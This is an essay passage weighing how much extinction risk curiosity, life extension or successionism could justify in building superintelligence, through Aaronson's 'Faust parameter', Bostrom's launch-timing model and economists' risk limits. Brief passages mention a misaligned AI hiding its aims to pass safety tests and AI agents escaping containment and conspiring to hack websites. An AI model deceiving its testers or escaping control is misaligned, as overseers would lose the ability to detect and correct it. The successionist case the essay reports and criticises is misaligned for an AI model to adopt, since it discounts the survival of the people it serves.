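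He wrote that throughout history people had been the only beings on Earth capable of intelligent conversation, and now there was another. A model clever enough to be frightening would surely be clever enough to prove theorems that people cannot. It might settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It might find the quantum theory of gravity, or explain what came before the Big Bang and why there is anything at all. He asked, "Be honest, wouldn't you like to find out?"

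He added that he would *not* want to find out if the whole human race were to die immediately afterwards, a condition that many retellings leave out. He might accept a chance of that in return for everyone learning the answers, so far as the questions have any. His limit, the Faust parameter, "might be as high as 0.02".

Put this way, the case for curiosity is stronger than its critics tend to allow. Understanding the world is part of what makes human life worth having, apart from any practical use. Some questions about the world are thousands of years old, and human minds may never answer them unaided. Nobody lives as though the smallest chance of disaster outweighs every possible good. Refusing *any* risk for knowledge would mean condemning a great deal of ordinary research, and anyone who accepts a tiny risk has already agreed that knowledge can justify some risk and has only to decide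 how much.

Aaronson's 2% limit looks large or small depending on how it is measured. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of killing everyone means an average of 160 million deaths, before counting future generations. But on the scale used earlier for Anna and Ben, where a future without superintelligence is worth 100 points and extinction zero, a 2% limit means that a future with all the answers is worth about 102 points (100 ÷ 0.98). He would be valuing every answer humanity has ever wanted at a fiftieth of everything else it has to look forward to. Many scientists who would recoil at the number of deaths might value the answers more highly than that if they saw only the points.

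The terms are also better than any real project could offer, because they guarantee the answers if the catastrophe doesn't happen. If a superintelligence that spared humanity had only a 50% chance of providing the answers, valuing them just as highly would justify a risk of about 1%.

Aaronson's Faust parameter is separate from his forecast, also about 2%, that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. A commenter on the post called his position inconsistent, arguing that nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below 30%. The commenter assumed Aaronson was using the Faust parameter to decide whether anyone should build AI, but he doesn't seem to have been. Two weeks later Aaronson wrote that the same race was about as likely, maybe more likely, to play a central part in *saving* humanity. After weighing everything together, he favoured continuing AI research "with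 extreme caution".

His much higher forecast for a catastrophe in which AI plays some part doesn't put him over his own limit either. AI would be involved in nearly everything, so that forecast includes nuclear wars and climate disasters that might happen even without it. Only the danger that AI adds should count toward the risk he would accept to get the answers.

### Sympathy for the feared mind

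In the same follow-up post, Aaronson gave a more personal reason for not being terrified. He had started college at 15 after years of fighting bullies and school administrators, and he saw his life as a protest against everyone who fears other people's intellect. Now his friends were asking him to fear a being "solely because it's alien and because it's so smart", before it had harmed anyone. If there were a war with such a being, he wrote, he didn't yet know which side he would be on, and he would at least like to hear the alien's side of the story.

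He called this an emotional answer to an emotional question and expected Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, to find thirty holes in the comparison. The comparison fails because schoolboys bully clever classmates who are no threat to them, whereas Yudkowsky fears an AI because it might be clever enough to kill everyone and nobody knows how to give it goals that would stop it.

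Aaronson argues that intelligence and good goals tend to go together. Education has improved people's aims as well as their abilities, he says, and in the Second World War the more moral side attracted the better scientists. A commenter on Aaronson's later post replied that German universities were among the best in the world up to the Nazi takeover. If Aaronson is right, catastrophe is less likely, but his argument has no bearing on how much danger is worth accepting for the sake of knowledge.

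Aaronson's remark about sides is different, because it makes the loss of humanity sound less bad. He qualified it the following year in *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, which describes a conversation about whether AI could be a worthy successor to humanity. He objected to "meat chauvinism", but thought that something like the Golden Rule might hold for all thriving civilisations. If the morality of future minds turned out to be utterly alien to ours, he said, he would find it hard to have any preferences about their future and would just want to enjoy life while he could.

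### When some of the answers arrived

Aaronson saw part of the reward he had hoped for in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the two theorems Aaronson had named in 2023. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

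Aaronson's posts from that year mix joy with dread. In August, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, he doubited that this was "literally our last year alive" but thought it was clearly the last year of mathematical research as he had known it. The next month, an OpenAI model helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he felt it "in the pit of my stomach" when he put his children to bed. He asked what future they could have, and conceded that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes. After another proof in November, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he called the run of breakthroughs a "terrifying rollercoaster" and prayed that it would end in a world he and his children would be glad to live in.

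Aaronson doesn't appear to have revised or repeated his Faust parameter of 0.02, but part of his 2023 case no longer holds. He had argued that wonder should outweigh fear while chatbots had killed nobody, and that people should hold their fire as long as the alien "hasn't drawn a weapon yet". By September 2026 he was counting AI agents that escape containment and conspire to hack websites among the old warnings that had come true. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he wanted mathematicians to press AI companies on pacing their progress, on alignment and on preventing a catastrophe for civilisation. He also dismissed the demand that companies stop using AI to solve open problems, which he thought would protect mathematicians' careers more than the public. He could hold all these views with the same Faust parameter and a much higher estimate of the danger.

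Humanity got a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without first having to survive a superintelligence, so at least some of the great questions can be answered without taking the full risk of building one. The remaining questions should then justify less risk, although Aaronson could fairly say that quantum gravity and consciousness were always the larger part of what there was to gain. But in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says that for three decades people had named this theorem in advance as a warning sign, and that methods which can prove it should also help make AI better at making AI. If so, pursuing the answers that don't require superintelligence may still bring the extinction risk closer.

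### Whether anyone is left to know

Knowledge needs someone to know it. Aaronson tells a story about the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who feared that the ship he was about to board might sink. Hardy sent colleagues a message claiming to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, so that if he drowned, the world might at least believe a proof had been lost with him. The joke works because a proof lost at sea is no use to anyone. If AI answered every question and then killed everyone, the answers would be about as useless, unless the machines themselves counted as knowing them, as a successionist might argue.

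This objection doesn't apply to Aaronson, because he ruled out the case in which everyone dies straight after learning the answers, and in the other 98% of cases people are around to enjoy them. It does apply to anyone who says that seeing the truth would be worth certain extinction. They can reply that a scholar who learns a great truth the day before she dies has still gained something worthwhile. But her death ends only her own use of that truth, whereas extinction would end all use of all knowledge. It would also prevent any discoveries people might have made more slowly without AI. Curiosity alone is therefore a reason to be careful with humanity's survival, and it favours the gamble only if AI would add a great deal of knowledge that people could never reach by a safer route.

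The 2026 proofs raise a harder difficulty, since people can have an answer and still not know much. The Riemann proof came as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) predicted that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that OpenAI's proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics and contained a "completely new bizarre code" that she called "alien craziness".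 Aaronson reported that apparently almost none of the 372 proofs had yet been understood by any human.

His 2023 bargain was that we should all *learn* the answers. A proof that nobody can follow may certify that a theorem is true, but we learn only a little from it. The best reply is that a machine able to find such proofs can also teach them. Moshkovitz did get an AI model to assemble a sensible statement of one step from claims scattered through the paper. She could also imagine a mathematical world that was "heavenly" for people with creative ideas. Most people could never have followed a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis anyway, and would have had to take an expert's word for it.

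Still, the Faust parameter leaves out the loss to researchers if they no longer make the discoveries themselves. Hinton spoke in 2015 of the sweetness of *discovery*, a pleasure that goes to the discoverer. Aaronson now doubts that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem. A researcher who builds a superintelligence out of love for discovery may find that it makes the discoveries first.

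### What waiting would cost

The mathematician David Hilbert reportedly said that if he woke after sleeping for a thousand years, his first question would be whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson quotes this as a sign of how much the problem mattered. It also shows that an extremely curious person could imagine waiting. If a pause in AI development only postponed the answers, a curious person would have much less reason to accept a risk to avoid the pause.

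How much lower the acceptable risk is depends on what the pause does. In the earlier example, a future is worth 100 points without the answers and 102 with them. If people would otherwise enjoy the answers for a thousand years, each year counting equally, a 20-year delay would lose a fiftieth of the two extra points, or 0.04 points. Avoiding that delay would justify an added extinction risk of at most about 0.04%, or one in 2,500. That is a fiftieth of Aaronson's limit, for someone who values knowledge exactly as he does.

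Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pause becomes permanent and the answers never come. The acceptable added risk rises to about 0.24%, which is six times what it was for delay alone but only about an eighth of Aaronson's 2%. The inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. For somebody motivated by curiosity, the chance of never getting the answers matters far more than the length of the wait. The added risk includes only the risk that waiting would remove. If a superintelligence built in 20 years would be just as dangerous as one built now, a pause would delay the answers without reducing the risk.

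In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, published in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably mean never developing superintelligence, and that this would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Wolajacy expects a pause to turn into an "AI winter" because progress depends on a flood of investment that would be hard to restart once investors took fright. The point about investment is plausible, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would never be developed. Wolajacy accepts that computer hardware would keep improving steadily and that this would be enough in the long run, so a pause seems more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it.

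Bostrom has done more than most to publicise the danger, but he shares the fear that the technology will never be fully developed. According to Khatchadourian, he told the Royal Society audience in 2015 that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity, and then urged them to think about safety before building it. These views are compatible because the tragedy he describes would come from abandoning machine intelligence permanently.

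In a 2023 post, Aaronson used nuclear power to argue against stopping AI development. He wrote that the activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world, but by making reactors so expensive they pushed it towards fossil fuels and climate change. Restraint can do enormous harm, and a temporary obstacle can last for decades. But the harm in his example came from burning coal and gas, not from a lack of knowledge. The example supports building AI for its practical benefits, but offers little support for building it out of curiosity.

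Another reason to think curious people would lose little by waiting is that mathematicians can absorb proofs only so fast. Once machines produce proofs faster than that, speeding the machines up doesn't help people understand a result sooner, because new proofs join a backlog. A pause could let readers catch up, though it would still delay any answer important enough for everyone to read first.

### Wanting to be there

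In July 2025, while launching his company xAI's Grok 4 model on a livestream, Elon Musk wondered aloud whether superhuman AI would be good or bad for humanity. He thought it would most likely be good, but he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because even then "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

Musk's remark was unscripted, so it should carry limited weight. He didn't say that "not good" meant extinction, give a probability, or claim that he was building AI because he wanted to watch what happened. "Reconciled" suggests that he believes the event is coming whatever he does and is looking for a consolation. But he owns one of the companies bringing it about, which makes the consolation an odd one.

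Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who campaigns against reckless development of AI, has described something close to this as common among the people building it. In a podcast interview in late 2025, he read out the impressions of a friend who had talked to many of them. The friend reported that beneath their arguments they had an emotional wish to meet and speak to the most intelligent entity they would ever encounter, and felt a thrill at lighting a fire to see what would happen. Harris named neither the friend nor the technologists. The account is second-hand at best, comes from someone who wants the public to be alarmed, and can't show how many people feel this way. It is easy to believe that some do, since Aaronson expressed, under his own name, a similar eagerness to learn everything the "alien" has to teach.

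Curiosity may explain what a person does without justifying it. Envy can explain why a man slashes his neighbour's tyres, but it doesn't count in favour of doing so. Oppenheimer and Dyson spoke of the bomb's appeal as an explanation rather than a justification, and Hinton spoke of the appeal of discovery in the same way.

Someone who wants to witness the arrival of a greater mind can answer that wanting something is usually a reason to pursue it. A person who longs to see a total eclipse has a good reason to travel to one, and needs no theory about the value of eclipses. People also value having been present at great events, and this would be the greatest. The wish does count, but on the same footing as other people's wishes, including the wish of several billion people to go on living. It is a good reason to take a risk with one's own life, but it doesn't settle whether anyone may take that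 risk for everybody else.

For someone who wishes to learn the answers personally, even a short delay can mean a total loss. If an AI that people could trust arrived in 2090, humanity would get its answers, but a man who is 55 today would almost certainly miss them. He can't dismiss a pause of 20 or 60 years as a small fraction of a thousand. People can therefore find out which motive they have by asking whether they would be content for others to learn the answers after they were dead. Hilbert's joke suggests that he might not have minded missing the announcement, as long as he could wake up later and hear about it.

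## The hope of escaping ageing and death

The 55-year-old who would die before the answers came in 2090 may well mind dying more than missing them. Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, gives him a more pressing reason than curiosity to want superintelligence soon. He will almost certainly die within a few decades if nobody builds it, but if all goes well, superintelligence could cure the diseases of old age in time to save him.

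Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much risk this reasoning could justify. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas without superintelligence people will go on dying, at a rate he puts at 170,000 a day. He instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of death each day. The operation might kill him, but if it succeeded he would live many more years in better health. Whether he should have it depends on the odds, how much longer and better he would live, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available if he waited.

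### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People who faced that risk every year and never aged would live another 1,400 years on average, since 1 ÷ 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

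(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The general version allows life to become better as well as longer. Let *m₀* be the yearly probability of dying without superintelligence, and *m₁* the yearly probability after a successful launch. Let *q₀* and *q₁* be the quality of a year of life before and after. If the yearly risk of death is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so life without superintelligence is worth *q₀*/*m₀* and life after a success is worth *q₁*/*m₁*. Launching is better on average if

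*x* < 1 − (*q₀m₁*)/(*q₁m₀*).

With equal quality, *m₀* = 1/40 and *m₁* = 1/1,400, this gives 97% again. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%. The 97% figure therefore depends on ending ageing. Someone who expects superintelligence to greatly improve medicine, but not to stop people growing old, should start from 33%. That is still higher than the 25% chance Amodei gave of things going really badly.

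Some readers took the calculation to mean that a 97% risk of extinction was acceptable. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that, given its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It leaves out how people feel about risk, how gains differ between people and whether waiting would make the launch safer. He also takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who exist, not those of possible future generations. He has said that he doesn't claim this view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered.

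### Choosing the date

Waiting may make superintelligence safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. If *r* is the rate of that decline, people alive today gain most, on average, from a launch when the risk has fallen to

*p\** = (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*).

Another year of research saves more expected life than that year's deaths take away, but only above this level. If an immediate launch would carry a 50% risk of extinction, his formula gives the following results.

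| Fall in the remaining risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waits are longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If it is very fast, the danger is soon gone, and if it is very slow, waiting adds too little safety to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime.

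Bostrom then adds three complications. Without them, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year. First, some people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Discounting later years by 3% a year reduces the value of living for centuries much more than the value of the next decade, so the best wait grows to 11.3 years. Second, if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, people lose more by waiting, and the best wait drops to 6.7 years. Third, ten extra years mean more to someone with 30 left than to someone with 1,390 left, and few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Economists represent this with a concave utility function, in which each added year counts for less than the one before. With the curvature Bostrom takes from health economics, the best wait is about 8.4 years.

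He concludes that such changes shift the date but not the basic result. That is true in this case but not for every row of the table. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting at 3% changes the result from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, and making later life twice as good changes it back. Nobody knows how fast safety research will reduce the risk, so the formula is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for setting a date.

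One of the assumptions also looks wrong in a way that favours haste. Bostrom assumes a constant 2.5% risk of death each year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. But most people's risk is concentrated in old age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the people alive. His model therefore counts about three times as many deaths as it should during a short pause. With 0.8% in the formula, the best wait in the 10% case grows from 9.4 years to almost 20, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%. The true answer would be somewhat shorter than 20 years, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged.

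### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once somebody builds AGI. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can examine the actual system, run it under restrictions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress at first, then about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress and a long period of slow progress once researchers have solved the easier problems.

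On these assumptions, a year of waiting adds the most safety just after AGI becomes available, and the best pause at that stage is often a few months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, it would even be better to develop AGI faster than at present, to reach that stage sooner, and then pause before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because a ship can cross open water quickly but should approach the dock slowly.

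The advice depends on the burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes. It also requires someone to be able to hold back a finished system worth a fortune. He notes that a leading company could pause only until a rival caught up, and that the leaders are currently only a few months apart. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including work moving into secret military programmes and a temporary ban becoming permanent.

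In his most elaborate model, developers test the system as they make it safer. If its true risk is 30%, it has a 30% chance of failing each test. Developers can launch quickly when the tests go well and wait when they don't, which is better than fixing a date in advance. But this treats the system as something that simply passes or fails, and the Swedish mathematician Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its intelligence or aims. He sees growing evidence of such awareness in present systems. If that is right, the most dangerous systems might pass most often, so good results would be a reason for suspicion.

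### Wealth is worth less than time

Charles Jones began with wealth, which Bostrom sets aside almost entirely, and his results help to show why longer life matters so much more than wealth. In his basic model, where the risk builds up with each year that AI is used, people with logarithmic utility should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. For comparison, Jones notes that living standards in the United States are about 50 times those in the least developed countries.

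He then considers a different gamble, in which the AI either kills everyone as soon as society adopts it or never kills anyone. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking for three possible rewards.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and life expectancy of 200 years |
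|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

People with a coefficient of 3 would accept a risk of only 2.6% in exchange for infinite wealth, because more money soon stops improving their lives. If faster growth came with a doubled lifespan, they would accept a risk of more than 25%.

Most of that increase comes from the lower death rate. Jones reduces the weight on future welfare by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and by another 1% for deaths. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the whole future worth a third more. Society should then accept a risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, even if nobody becomes any richer. Dying of cancer and being killed by AI are both losses of life, so a lower risk of one can make up for a higher risk of the other.

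In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones cautions that none of his results is a prediction or a recommendation. His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), shows that even people who care only about their own survival should pay a good deal to make AI safer. For comparison, society in effect spent about 4% of a year's output to fight Covid-19, which he treats as a mortality risk of 0.3%. He ran ten million simulations with an extinction risk between zero and 2%, giving no weight to future generations. The best level of spending averaged about 8% of output, although it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. Someone who wants superintelligence in order to live longer therefore has reason to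 want that money spent first.

### Humanity is not a dying patient

Growiec and Prettner calculate far lower limits on the p(doom) a benevolent planner would tolerate. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year and the risk-aversion coefficient is 1.5. The planner should then refuse any immediate risk of extinction above 0.28%. With logarithmic utility the limit rises to 45%, and with a coefficient of 2 it drops to about one in 87,000. They also find that, in the main case, accepting *certain* extinction would be worthwhile only if it came at least 196 years after AI takes over.

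Their result differs from Jones's partly because they assume people are already closer to the maximum welfare that wealth can provide. The figures in their main case imply that people today have about 99.5% of that maximum, so growth can add almost nothing. Jones chose his numbers to match what Americans will pay for their safety, which seems a better-grounded method. With a coefficient of 2, his numbers imply that people have about 86% of the maximum. The 0.28% limit is therefore probably too strict even for wealth alone, though Jones's own limits for wealth are still only a few per cent.

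The more important difference is that Growiec and Prettner leave out longer lives. They acknowledge that AI might reduce other dangers, as Jones supposes, but reply that the other dangers to humanity are tiny compared with the one AI would introduce. That is a good reply about pandemics and asteroids, which threaten the species, but it doesn't answer Jones's point about cancer and heart disease, which kill individuals.

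In their model the death of an individual hardly counts, because others are born and humanity goes on. Nothing protects the species against extinction, so they suggest that people may reasonably accept a greater risk to their own lives than to the species. The surgery analogy is weakest here. Whether it works depends on whether the patient is the eight billion people alive today or the human race. Each of those people is dying, but the human race isn't, so it doesn't need a desperate operation.

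### The people who come later

Bostrom's earlier writing about quadrillions of possible future people helped to found longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks. Häggström was shocked that Bostrom's new paper leaves those people out. He accuses Bostrom of framing the paper so that he can publish striking conclusions in favour of haste and, when anyone objects, say that he was only exploring one point of view.

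Bostrom replied to similar complaints that philosophers routinely work out what a position implies without adopting it. He added that governments already spend far more on people alive now than on those who might live thousands of years from now. Both points are fair, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any, and a little concern for them changes the result a lot. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations should wait almost 20 years rather than 9.4. The risk of extinction at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

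Bostrom remarks in a footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. His model therefore scores a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a randomly chosen 97% of people, if survivors get very long lives in either case. Hardly anyone would find the second bargain acceptable, but the first is arguably worse, because in the second the surviving 3% could have children and carry on, which the model leaves out. Bostrom answers that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes. This explains why the lottery seems monstrous, but it doesn't make extinction less bad. Jones acknowledges making the same simplification. He notes that many people don't regard a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of a tenth of the population,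 and that their limits on acceptable risk would be lower than his.

However, Jones shows that counting future generations can make a planner less cautious if those generations would also live longer. When he gives later years much more weight, halving the death rate cuts the yearly shrinkage of the future's value from 0.55% to 0.05%. The highest acceptable extinction risk is then 1 − 0.05/0.55, or about 91%, even for very risk-averse people. In a simpler case, the same number of people are born each year forever, so doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve this.

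The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the medicine must be developed now or never. If people could develop it a century later at much lower risk, nearly all future generations would still benefit, and only those who died in the meantime would miss out. Bostrom himself noted in 2003 that, for someone who counts future people equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. The case for taking a large risk *soon* rests almost entirely on the benefit to people alive today.

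### Other ways to live longer

Bostrom concedes that effective anti-ageing treatments from a source other than AI could considerably delay the best launch date. If people became confident that the rate of ageing would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait perhaps 50 years for AI to become safe, with no greater risk of dying in that time than they now face in less than ten. The prospect of such a treatment would be enough to delay the best date, since people who expect it can already expect to live longer.

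He models the pace of safety research in great detail and works out how such a breakthrough would change the date, but he never estimates how likely the breakthrough is. This omission matters because the 97% limit depends on that likelihood. If there is a one-in-five chance that ordinary medical progress gives people now alive the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence is 312 years instead of 40, and the limit falls to 78%. If the chance is one in two, the limit falls to 49%. These chances are illustrative and may well be too hopeful. Bostrom points out that research on ageing has been slow so far, and that new drugs need long clinical trials before they can reach the whole world.

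AI short of superintelligence could help people escape ageing and death. Jones ends his 2025 slides by asking whether society should concentrate on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research, to reduce the danger. Nobody can be sure that narrow systems would be enough to defeat ageing, but people who want only to avoid dying should prioritise them over a general superintelligence. Anyone who would still want superintelligence after ageing was cured must have another reason.

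### Old and young

A launch date that is best on average can be bad for most individuals. In the 10% case, Bostrom's formula puts the best date about four months away for a person with ten years left to live, and almost 13 years away for a person with 60 years left. The real difference is larger, because he assumes that people would die after superintelligence at the same rate as healthy 20-year-olds. On that assumption, superintelligence wouldn't reduce a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying next year, so she would lose little by waiting for decades, unlike her grandfather.

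Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. He expects the old, the sick and the poor to favour an earlier launch date, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, would therefore choose an earlier date than the average suggests. He rejects the opposing view that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more of it, which would favour the young and a much later launch. He argues that people grow tired of the illness and loneliness of old age rather than of life itself. He notes that even under present conditions, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

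That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's. Bostrom replies that young people love their parents and grandparents too, so concern for relatives roughly cancels out. But the two kinds of concern aren't equally strong. A child killed at six loses much more of a normal life than a grandmother who dies at 85, which is why many old people would refuse treatment that put a grandchild in danger.

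The models also assume that everyone alive would get the treatment. If only one person in ten received it and the others kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years, and a risk of up to 77% would still raise the average. The other nine people in ten would face the danger without gaining any extra life. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals would probably gain more than others, but he leaves the question out of his paper. It matters for his claim that the poor should want to hurry, since expensive new medicine usually reaches them last.

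### What people say they want

Häggström doubts that most people want anything like what these models assume. He expects that if you asked the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would dismiss the question as absurd rather than accept even 1%. He cites no survey for this guess, but it fits the fact that societies put very little effort into fighting ageing itself, although they spend enormous sums on treating the diseases it causes.

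Bostrom can reply that people who have never seen ageing cured aren't good judges of what they would gain, and that he has already allowed for caution about risk. But in the simple choice between launching and never launching, that allowance lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. It rests on estimates from health economists who studied lives of ordinary length, and he extends their curve to 1,400 years. According to that curve, a person who would refuse a 50% chance of immediate death to double her remaining life would accept a 90% chance to multiply it by 35. If that seems absurd, the curve is probably wrong for such long lives, and so are the high limits that rest on it.

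People also want things that a count of life-years leaves out. They may want their children to have children, their language to survive, or the world not to end, and they can still care about these things on their deathbeds. Others fear fates worse than death, such as lasting subjection to a machine or to whoever controls it, but Bostrom's model has no outcome worse than dying. He also points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable, though this is reassuring only if the survivors would have lives worth living.

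Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more eager than most to hurry, but he finds the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He argues that developers would at least need the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He accepts that experts may sometimes know what is good for people better than they do themselves, but not when pursuing longer lives means a 95% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom's formula does favour an immediate launch at that level of risk, but only when safety research achieves almost nothing.

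### Who holds this hope

Only Bostrom writes as if he hopes for the result himself. He describes doctors regrowing the neurons of Alzheimer's patients, and imagines old people restored to youth in a world "teeming with marvels". But he never says what risk he would personally accept, as Aaronson did for knowledge. Jones built his models out of curiosity about the trade-off, and was surprised at how much risk they allowed. Growiec and Prettner concluded that a planner with realistic preferences should almost always refuse. Philosophers and economists can show that the hope would justify a large risk under certain assumptions, but their calculations are not evidence that people who build AI are acting on that hope.

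There is much less evidence about the people building AI. Häggström fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage Dario Amodei, whose essay *Machines of Loving Grace* looks forward to a century of scientific progress in a decade. But he thinks glory and ambition drive Amodei. This is a critic's guess about Amodei's motives, and Häggström quotes nothing in which Amodei offers to risk extinction for a longer life. Sam Altman told a technology conference in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. SIEPR reports that he did not appear to be joking. He did not mention curing old age as a benefit.

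## The argument that machines should succeed humanity

People who want superintelligence for its answers or its medicine get nothing if it kills everyone. A successionist may regard that outcome as a partial loss, no loss, or a gain.

Their reasoning has five steps:

1. What makes a world good is some quality of the minds in it, such as consciousness, happiness or intelligence. Their species doesn't matter in itself.
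2. A mind could have this quality whether it ran on brain cells or on silicon.
3. Machines could have more of it than people do, or the same resources could support more machines than people.
4. A world of such machines could therefore be as good as the human world, or better, with no people left in it.
5. We ought to bring about the better world, or at least not stand in its way.

Many people who would hate the conclusion accept much of the argument. They would think it wrong to torture an extraterrestrial that could feel pain, even though it wasn't human. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) disowns his former belief that AI should replace us but still finds the physical claims hard to fault. He writes that people are organic machines and that no law of science or engineering keeps them ahead of inorganic machines forever.

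But being more capable is different from mattering more. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel observes that most philosophers think nothing matters more than a human being, and their phrase "full moral status" suggests a maximum. He asks whether some future being could matter more than we do, but the successionists' argument doesn't require one that does. If a machine mind mattered as much as a human mind, and the Earth could support ten times as many machine minds as human ones, adding up everyone's welfare would still favour the machines. Someone who denies that welfare adds up in this way can reject the argument at that step.

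The step from saying a world would be better to saying we ought to create it needs the most defence. Even if a better world than ours is possible, perhaps no one has the right to create it by replacing us.

### Predicting succession and defending it

Successionists often add that humanity will lose its place whatever anyone wants. Richard Sutton made this prediction in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he had received the Turing Award, the highest in computer science, that March. He argued that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, and that they won't stop at the human level. He also argued that the most intelligent beings gain resources and power over time. From these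 four claims he concluded that AI, or people augmented by it, will inevitably take over.

Even if all four claims are true, the successors could still be cruel. Sutton accepted in the interview that the outcome might be good or bad. He is less careful in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, where he suggests seeing AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach and concludes that people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". That conclusion doesn't follow from inevitability, since everyone's death is inevitable too and doctors still treat their patients.

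Calling AI the next stage of evolution leaves the same gap. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies of itself, and it has produced tapeworms as well as people. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who takes comfort in being part of a grand scheme that leads the universe from lower to higher complexity. But complexity is an odd thing to want for its own sake. By one standard mathematical measure, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a thing, random noise is more complex than any orderly pattern of the same size.

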